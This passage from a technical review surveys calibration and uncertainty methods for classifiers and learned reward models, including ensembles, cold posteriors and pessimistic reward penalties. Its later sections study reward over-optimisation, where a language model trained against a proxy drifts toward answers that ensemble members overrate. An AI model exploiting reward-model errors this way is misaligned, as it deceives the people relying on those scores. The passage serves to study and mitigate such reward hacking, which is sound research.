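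Their remedy freezes a copy of the early network and penalises the later network for moving away from the copy's predictions. They report better calibration than earlier methods across eight models, including three language models.

### Corrupted pictures

Temperature scaling fits its single parameter to data that resembles the training set. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested such methods under distribution shift and found that temperature scaling often fails even when the shift is moderate. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) follows the 2019 procedure to compare older methods with BatchEnsemble, a newer kind of ensemble. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, then tested on ordinary test images and on copies with the most severe of five levels of corruption, such as noise and blur. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an expected calibration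 error (ECE) of 0.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest calibration error on both sets, but its error was almost thirty times higher on one than on the other. On the set with the higher error, it was right 57.5% of the time, and its average confidence was about 78% if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

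On the corrupted pictures, the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the epistemic part of its uncertainty by the entropy formula, rose less than fivefold, from 0.037 to 0.176, while its error rate rose almost ninefold. A pessimistic agent that set its penalty for disagreement using ordinary pictures would probably subtract too little on corrupted ones.

### Other ways to build an ensemble

BatchEnsemble is meant to provide the benefits of an ensemble without training several networks. All members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales its rows and columns with two short lists of numbers. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need about 1,050,000 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000.

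In the CIFAR-10 test, BatchEnsemble was hardly better calibrated than a single network. Its members barely disagreed, with the epistemic part of the uncertainty at 0.002 on ordinary images and 0.008 on corrupted ones. Zamyatin and colleagues also trained small four-member ensembles on handwritten digits and found that the members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical answers, even on unfamiliar images. They note that the method's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

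By contrast, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. To create a distribution shift, they moved examples with extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. On California, one of the two regression datasets, both methods had a root-mean-square error of about 0.18 on the shifted data, compared with 0.54 for a single network.

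Their predicted variances differed much more. With a mean squared error of 0.18², or about 0.03, the average predicted variance should also be about 0.03. The deep ensemble's was 0.417, about thirteen times too high, and BatchEnsemble's was 0.111, more than three times too high. The single network's was only 0.044, although its mean squared error was about 0.29. Its prediction intervals still scored best for calibration on this dataset, probably because such scores count how often the truth falls outside an interval, not how far outside. Ensembles were too confident on damaged images but too cautious here, so no fixed correction would work for both.

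The networks in a deep ensemble all train on the same data, whereas a cross-validation ensemble splits the data into five parts and trains each of five networks on a different four. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) compares the two methods on outlining organs or other structures in medical images. Seven of the 14 earlier studies it examines used cross-validation but called the result a deep ensemble.

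True deep ensembles produced outlines as accurate as those from cross-validation ensembles and were better calibrated on familiar scans. Their average calibration error on three datasets was 0.167, 0.183 and 0.179, compared with 0.193, 0.196 and 0.199 for cross-validation ensembles. But on two of the datasets, the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty matched disagreement between human experts more closely. On scans from other hospitals or with unusual anatomy, neither type was consistently better.

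### Frozen features under cloud

Some reward-model ensembles consist of small heads on one frozen model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on the features of each of 16 frozen image models and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

On clean images, the average ECE was 0.034 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. Under the third of five levels of cloud, it rose to 0.400 and 0.241, and average accuracy across all 16 models fell from 84% to 34%. None of three standard remedies restored calibration:

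- Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left the two groups at 0.403 and 0.251.
- Ensembles of five linear heads helped somewhat at the third level. For one model, they cut the error by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.
- A Gaussian-process head roughly halved the error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

The weak result for linear heads is unsurprising because fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so heads trained for long enough on the same data end up similar. None of them can use information that the frozen features leave out, either. Lehmann and colleagues found that the features of the satellite-pretrained models changed less under damage than those of the other models, which may be why the heads stayed confident. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because one model whose features changed equally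 little was the least overconfident.

Good calibration on clean images didn't predict good calibration under cloud. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 between the models' calibration rankings on clean images and at the third level of cloud.

Another test used a simple form of deference, in which the classifier hands its least confident 10% of images to a person. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest. As damage to the images increased, the gain shrank to zero, and for some models it became slightly negative, because the classifiers were often confident about the images they got wrong.

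No method stayed calibrated under severe shift in these image tests. Deep ensembles came closest on CIFAR-10, with an error of about 0.2. The Gaussian-process head came closest under heavy cloud but did worst on clean images.

### The cold posterior

Deep ensembles and linear heads are crude substitutes for a posterior, so better approximations might be expected to do better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that careful sampling from the posterior made predictions worse than a single ordinary network's. Sharpening the posterior improved them:

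P_T(w | data) ∝ P(w | data)^(1/T)

Here w is one setting of the weights and T is the temperature, which now acts on the posterior instead of the scores. Setting T = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior, which counts each example 1/T times. At T = 0.1, the writing assistant that gave brevity odds of 2 to 1 would give it odds of 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

For the image classifier ResNet-20, accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10 improved markedly once the temperature T fell below 0.1, and were still better at T = 0.0001 than at T = 1. For a text model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2. If Bayes' rule (T = 1) predicts worse than a rule that overcounts the evidence (T < 1), it is unclear why anyone should approximate it more accurately.

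Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler caused the cold posterior effect. On artificial data, generated so that T = 1 had to be best, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and did best at T = 1. They then suspected the prior. Networks drawn from their standard normal prior tended to put nearly all pictures into the same few classes, which is implausible as a prior belief. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, and they didn't identify its cause.

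Other researchers have proposed three main explanations:

Data augmentation trains image classifiers on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture. It doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule because the copies aren't independent examples. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared for ResNet-20. But augmentation can't fully explain the effect, because the text model had shown it without augmentation.

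Suppose the makers of a dataset curate it by keeping only the pictures that three labellers label the same way. If each labeller independently picks "cat" with probability 0.8, all three pick it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. A model that accounts for this raises each label's probability to the power of 3, which sharpens the likelihood as a temperature of 1/3 would. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports a cold posterior under strict artificial curation, but not in a real curated dataset.

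A prior matters more when there is less data. Noci and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the training data and found that the cold posterior effect, in which sharpening the posterior improves predictions, grew stronger as the subsets got smaller. This suggests that a poor prior contributes to the effect.

Each of the three factors could produce the effect alone, so Noci and colleagues don't expect a single simple fix. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that the text model had its best accuracy and log loss at T = 1 when they sampled it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They had also changed the prior's variance from 1 to 1/40, so the better sampler may not fully explain this result.

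Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, argue that the various causes of the cold posterior effect all make the network treat clean labels as noisier than they are and underfit them. They designed a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, and with it Bayes' rule at T = 1 nearly matched a cold posterior. The prior can make sampling unstable, though starting from an already trained network helps. On this account, the fault lies with the usual priors for network weights, which express beliefs that nobody holds about these datasets, rather than with Bayes' rule.

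That is awkward for safety designs, because the proofs about deference and pessimism assume a sensible prior. Cooling the posterior is a risky substitute, because a temperature chosen to improve average predictions can remove the unlikely hypothesis on which caution depends. The pump's three models had weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and a pessimistic agent with β = 96% kept the 5% model, the cracked pipe, in its set. At T = 1/2 that model's weight falls to about 0.5%, so it drops out of the set and the agent raises the pressure.

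It is also unclear whether reward models need cooling. They learn from noisy human choices, whereas image benchmarks have unusually clean labels. When the model class does not contain the true hypothesis, statisticians have recommended a temperature above 1, the opposite of cooling, to keep the posterior from becoming certain too quickly.

### The posterior under shift

In their main experiment, Izmailov and colleagues tested a posterior that they made as exact as they could with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Sampling for the CIFAR-10 classifier took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. The table gives each method's accuracy and the share of images on which its top answer matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. The results for corrupted images are averages over all types and levels of corruption.

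| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

(The agreement figures in the first row compare one sampling run with the other two.)

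Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate on corrupted ones, where it did no better than a single network. On clean images it was somewhat underconfident, and deep ensembles and variational inference were better calibrated. Deep ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo disagreed on the top prediction for about one corrupted image in five, so an ensemble's good results don't show that it resembles the posterior.

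The accuracy is probably poor because the posterior keeps the prior's randomness in every weight that the data don't constrain. If 100 pixels are black in every training picture, their weights never affect the loss. Ordinary training with a weight penalty shrinks these weights to zero, but posterior samples still draw them from the prior. This correctly reflects the lack of data about them, but it adds noise to the predictions when the pixels are no longer black. For example, if noise later sets each pixel to 0.5 and the prior variance is 1/5, the weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2.2 to a unit's input.

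The same randomness could help a network notice unfamiliar pictures. Izmailov and colleagues measured detection by the chance that the network is less confident about a random unfamiliar picture than about a random familiar one. For house numbers, that chance was 88% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 85% with a deep ensemble. For photographs from 100 other classes, it was about 86% and 85%. A specialised detector that measures distance between features reached 99% on the house numbers and 88% on the photographs. An agent that only needs to know when to ask for help might do better with such a detector than with a more exact posterior.

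### Scoring several predictions together

Scores for single predictions can't distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands on the same unknown side, because the right forecast for one toss is 50/50 for both coins and has a log loss of 0.69 nats. When ten tosses of the second coin are scored together, a forecast of independent fair tosses has a log loss of 6.9 nats, while a forecast split evenly between all heads and all tails has a loss of 0.69 nats.

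Osband and colleagues proved that a network with a small loss on single predictions can still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas a small loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal choices. If a network's joint prediction has a KL divergence of d from the exact one and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the network misjudges any action's expected reward by at most √(d/2). The expected reward of the action that looks best is therefore at most twice that amount below the optimum, or 0.1 when d is 0.005.

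"Epistemic Neural Networks" compares the methods on the Neural Testbed, an open benchmark that uses randomly generated networks to produce data. After tuning, all the methods scored about the same on single predictions. On joint predictions, an epinet beat an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adding an epinet to a trained classifier barely changed its single predictions, but the combined model's joint predictions were much better than those of 100 separately trained classifiers.

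The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than it looks. Randomly chosen photographs reveal little about each other's labels, so the test draws repeatedly from small groups of pictures. Identical pictures almost always have the same label in ImageNet, so a network can improve its score a lot just by predicting that labels repeat. In Johnson and colleagues' test on pictures with many human labels, an epinet underestimated its squared error almost fivefold. Joint scores measure something more useful than single-prediction scores do, but a method can rank first on them and still understate its uncertainty.

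### Inputs that the agent chooses

Researchers chose the inputs in all these tests, whereas an agent looks for the inputs with the highest estimated reward. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers that are all equally good, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its 95% intervals, each 0.2 either side of the estimate, contain the true reward for about 950 answers, so it passes a calibration test. But the answer with the highest score is overrated by about 0.32 on average, and its interval almost never contains the true reward. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty doesn't change the choice, because every answer has the same uncertainty.

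A correct posterior wouldn't have this error, because its prior would reflect how little the answers differ and would pull every estimate towards the same value. The safety proofs need a correct posterior, which is a stronger property than calibration on average.

Rare inputs cause a similar problem. If the network badly misjudges a type of input that occurs once in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including even one. But an agent that finds such inputs rewarding could produce them every time.

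A held-out test can rule out a network for a safety design, because a network that is overconfident on familiar inputs is unlikely to be reliable on those the agent produces. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the network is reliable. Testers can get better evidence by scoring the network on inputs the agent has produced, although one ensemble failed on data its own planner gathered. They also have to repeat the test as the agent learns, because changes in its behaviour can lead it to inputs the last test didn't cover.

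## Tests of uncertainty in learned reward models

Testers can't check a reward model against the true reward of an answer, as they can check a classifier against the correct label of a picture. They see only which of two answers a person chose, and the same person might choose differently another day. To test the model, they can either build an artificial judge whose preferences they know exactly or compare the model's predicted choices with a large number of real ones.

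### Summaries and an artificial judge

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble of reward models on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and used 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to test it on unfamiliar text. Every member started as a copy of the same small language model, with between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each member, they replaced the final layer with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the training comparisons.

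The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, especially with larger models and more data, but the disagreement between members was less useful. Gleave and Irving tested it with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that people label. The algorithm picked one comparison from each random set of 16 until it had 4,096 labels. The rule was either to pick the comparison the members disagreed about most, to pick the one whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, or to use Thompson sampling. None of these rules did significantly better than picking at random.

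The picking rules or the dataset might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty directly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, took its choice probabilities as the truth, and drew artificial choices from them. They then trained ensembles on some of these choices. They knew the true probability for every pair, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each and check whether it was larger where the members disagreed more. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, where 1 would be a perfect match. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The test was favourable to the ensembles, because the artificial choices followed the logistic choice rule exactly, unlike real people's choices.

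Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its starting point, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggest training several language models from scratch or using ensembles of thousands. Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar method reduced the labels needed in about three quarters of their robotics and game tasks. Gleave and Irving's 2022 result covers only summaries and small models, so it doesn't show that every reward ensemble fails.

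Shared errors are a problem for any ensemble, however it is trained. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits the errors of a group of judges into a part they share and a part specific to each judge, and points out that disagreement reveals only the specific part. If five reward models all overrate long answers by 1 point and otherwise differ by about 0.2, their disagreement is about 0.2, although their error is about 1.

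Disagreement between reward models can also look larger than it is. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data, and the models gave widely varying scores to one factual answer about who created Superman. But training on comparisons doesn't determine the zero point of a reward, so some of this spread may come from offsets that don't change any prediction.

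### An error measure for bounds

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tests reward bounds against recorded choices, without an artificial judge. It first turns the bounds on two rewards into bounds on a preference:

upper bound on P(A preferred to B) = σ(highest reward of A − lowest reward of B)

If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, each plus or minus 0.4, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, with a lower bound of 55% and an upper bound of 86%. The lower bound uses A's lowest reward and B's highest.

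The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts the pairs into bins by their upper bound and counts only violations:

EBCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · max(share choosing A in bin m − average upper bound in bin m, 0)

If people choose A in 90% of the pairs in a bin whose upper bound averages 86%, the gap is 0.04. If they choose A in 60%, the gap is zero. Every pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order, so the lower bounds have the same error as the upper bounds.

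EBCE doesn't penalise bounds that are too wide. A model that bounded every preference probability between 0% and 100% would have an EBCE of zero. Averaging over a bin can also hide bad bounds. Suppose the upper bound is 80% for every pair in a bin, but the true chance is 95% for half of them and 55% for the rest. The average is 75%, so the measured error is zero even though the bound is wrong for half the pairs. A tester with one recorded choice per pair can't tell the two halves apart.

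The researchers, at ETH Zurich, therefore add a ranking score that favours narrow bounds when they are right. A prediction is confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is:

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of these and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.476 − 0.111, or about 0.37. If it reported no uncertainty, every prediction would be confident and its score would rise to about 0.40. But an agent that acts only on confident predictions would then be wrong 20% of the time instead of 9%. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs. They first look for training settings with a calibration error below 0.05 for predictions and 0.01 for bounds, which limits this problem.

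### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork versions with up to 8 billion that developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained on three datasets:

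- UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons based on feedback from AI models
- a Skywork dataset, with about 77,000
- the dataset for the Tulu 3 language model, with about 273,000

The reward models were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The tests of adapters and dropout only included models of up to 4 billion parameters.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but scored below the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Both methods that use frozen features did much better with a Skywork model, whose features already suited the task. With an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their uncertainty estimates could probably have been better.

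The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident errors fell. For an agent that relies on its uncertainty to decide when to stop, the confident errors matter most.

For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the calibration error was below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. Across all experiments, the error for bounds was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

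These errors are weaker evidence of good calibration than they appear. A gap of 0.1 means that people might choose an answer 65% of the time when the model predicts 75%. The smaller models' predictions also clustered around 50%, and because every pair appears in both orders, a model that predicted 50% for everything would have a calibration error of zero. The width of the bounds also depends partly on the researchers' choice of two standard deviations for the small heads and dropout, and half of one for the Bayesian head.

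### Calibration and accuracy

More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports three results on RewardBench for models with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Probabilistic reward model | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| The same, with an added fine-tuning method | 90.9% | 0.052 |

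Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks the best of four answers. Calibration was strongly but not perfectly correlated with the overall score. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is a less reliable guide in mathematics because one small mistake can ruin a whole answer.

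They also proved that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on longer rankings. Suppose people are equally likely to rank three answers A, B and C in any of the six possible orders. A model gives a probability of 1/3 each to the orders A-B-C and C-B-A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives B a 1/6 chance of being the favourite, when the true chance is 1/3. A system that generates several answers and keeps the best one needs accurate probabilities of each answer being the favourite.

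Some good results depend on a correction fitted to the test data. *WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on conversations with real users, has a calibration error of 0.028 on the RM-Bench benchmark. Its developers used half of the benchmark to fit two numbers that turn score gaps into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The result shows that the score gaps carry usable information about confidence, but the same two numbers may not work on other data. In the image tests, a similar correction failed when the data shifted.

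### When people disagree

A reward model that gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being preferred may lack data, or it may have learned correctly that people are divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 and 12,000 answer pairs, each judged by three to five people. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers checked by hand, answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and similar faults contributed to only 14% and 24%. Most disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or from unclear prompts.

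Standard reward models didn't reflect disagreement among annotators. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored its preferred answer an average of 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points above when each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could identify the pairs that divided annotators. The last column of the table gives the probability that a model rates a random pair that divided annotators as more divisive than a random pair on which they agreed, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

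| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy | Identifying divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Mean and variance for each answer | 66.4% | 0.615 |

The last model predicts a distribution of ratings for each answer and learns from every annotator's judgement, including whether the preference was slight or strong. It is as accurate as the others and better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree, though still far from reliable at this. However, its variance measures how much people differ, so more data would make the estimate of that variance more accurate but not smaller.

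*RewardUQ* instead assumes that each answer has one fixed reward and that all randomness comes from people's choices. With enough data, a model's bounds can therefore become narrow even when annotators are evenly split over an answer. Narrow bounds give an assistant no reason to ask what its user prefers, as in the earlier example of users split over brevity.

Some researchers build ensembles to represent different people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the share of members that prefer an answer matches the share of annotators who do. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, seven of ten equally weighted members should too. An ensemble that exactly copied the preferences of 25 randomly drawn annotators would have an average squared error of at most 0.01. In practice, designers see only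 scattered comparisons, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. Their ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

The members of a pairwise calibrated ensemble should keep disagreeing no matter how much data they are trained on, whereas those of an ensemble that represents ignorance should come to agree. A pessimistic agent that judged each answer by the lowest score any member gave it would treat the two ensembles alike. It would therefore let any minority of members in a pairwise calibrated ensemble veto an answer, even when people's preferences were fully known.

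Anonymous comparisons also can't show how one person's preferences relate to each other. Suppose half the annotators prefer the short answer to a cooking question, and half prefer the short answer to a legal question. The recorded shares are identical whether these are the same people or different people. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same data. As with the two coins, the predictions for single choices are right but the joint prediction is unknown, and an assistant needs the joint prediction to learn from what its user chose last time.

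### Who wrote the answers

Calibration also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tests process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and estimate the chance that it will succeed. These estimates were consistently higher than the actual chance of success, especially when weaker language models wrote the solutions or when the problems were harder, as in recent rounds of the AIME mathematics contest. The same score can therefore mean a much lower chance of success for one language model than for another. Correcting the estimates removed most of this bias across the language models and datasets tested.

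RewardBench's answer pairs are fixed in advance, and no language model wrote them to score highly on the reward model under test. The ETH Zurich researchers left out reinforcement learning because its instabilities would make it hard to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This makes the comparison of the four methods cleaner, but a test on fixed answers can't show whether the bounds still hold once reinforcement learning favours answers that the reward model overrates.

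## Experiments that penalise uncertain rewards during training

Since 2023, several groups have trained language models with a penalty for uncertain rewards and checked whether the answers improved or only their scores did.

### Over-optimisation and the gold reward

Over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while answer quality falls, is hard to measure. Experimenters need true rewards for thousands of answers at every stage of training, and human judges are too slow and expensive to provide them.

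In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a setup in which a large reward model, called the gold model, replaces human labellers and labels pairs of answers. A much smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, a language model trains against the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. Over-optimisation persisted at every proxy size, although larger proxies and more data reduced it.

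Experimenters optimise against the proxy in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers with the language model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the KL divergence from the original model is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even 12,500 answers per prompt give 8.4 nats. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, changes the weights in many small steps and can move the model much further from the original.

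### Three rules and one formula

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of an ensemble into one reward:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance between members, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

One ensemble member that badly overrates an answer can raise the answer's mean reward, so the mean isn't pessimistic. The minimum avoids this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.

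Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or truncations of one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the members' scores r. The formula gives the lowest value an imagined adversary can reach by choosing the members' weights to minimise the weighted mean score plus β times the KL divergence, in nats, from equal weights. If β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

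If eight of ten ensemble members score an answer 2 and the other two score it −4, the mean is 0.8, the minimum is −4, and the sample variance is 6.4.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −3.2 | −5.6 |
| 0.1 | −3.8 | −31.2 |

At β = 0.5, the adversary moves nearly all the probability onto the two low scores. The KL divergence from uniform weights is then about ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.8, so the result is −4 + 0.8 = −3.2. The variance rule gives −5.6, which is lower than any member's score, so no weighting of the ten members could produce it. The rule fails here because it assumes normally distributed scores, and these scores form two clusters.

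Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for the small ensembles people use, because a few members aren't enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is poor, with a typical relative error of 71% for five members.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, though the two serve different purposes and needn't be equal. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1 in the PPO runs where they tracked the variance. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether their setting works better.

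According to the same paper, a posterior does not make an agent cautious by itself, so designers have to choose pessimism and add it to the beliefs. A different derivation, which treats good behaviour as evidence to condition on, gives the formula without either minus sign, and uncertainty then raises the reward. At β = 0.5, the ten members' scores give 1.9 instead of −3.2.

None of the rules helps if all the members make the same error. If the answer's true value is −4 but all ten members give it 2, the variance is zero and the mean, the minimum and the exact formula all return 2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no statistic of the members' scores can detect this, since the scores would be identical if the answer really were worth 2. The pessimistic agents in the earlier theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the set contains a correct hypothesis, but there is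 no guarantee that a set of five fine-tuned networks does.

### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In half the setups, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

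In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance produced no over-optimisation even at n = 12,500, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. The percentage gains depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero, which comparisons do not determine, so the shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gains.

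Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which had no notable effect on performance. With a single proxy, eliminating over-optimisation through the KL penalty alone required a weight of 0.2 and gave a much lower final gold score. The KL penalty lowers the score more on its own because it applies regardless of how reliable a reward is.

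During PPO on noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble's members rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. So the language model was moving towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty prevented most of that. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, ensembles of three did noticeably worse, and the results changed little over a wide range of λ.

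This is the most favourable large result for ensemble pessimism, partly because the label errors were random and so didn't favour any particular kind of answer. Real annotators also share biases, which every ensemble member can learn.

### Members with separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a digital assistant. In a third task, the reward was whether a news summary agreed with its source, which the reward models learned from labelled text pairs. To test Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members with the same pretraining are too similar, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned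 each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on answers produced by optimisation. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. When a reward model chose the best answer, others with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower. This gap remained in larger models. Ensemble members that share their pretraining therefore share many of their errors, and their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

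Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five using best-of-n sampling and a larger T5 reward model as the judge. For Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter members and the mean rule, the chosen answers beat those of the starting model at these rates:

| Reward used to choose the answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five members with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
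| Five members with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The separately pretrained ensemble cut the share of losses by about a third. It also did best in reinforcement learning. The judge's score fell during training for many single models and many ensembles with shared pretraining, but rarely for ensembles with separate pretraining. Neither kind of ensemble helped much on the news summaries.

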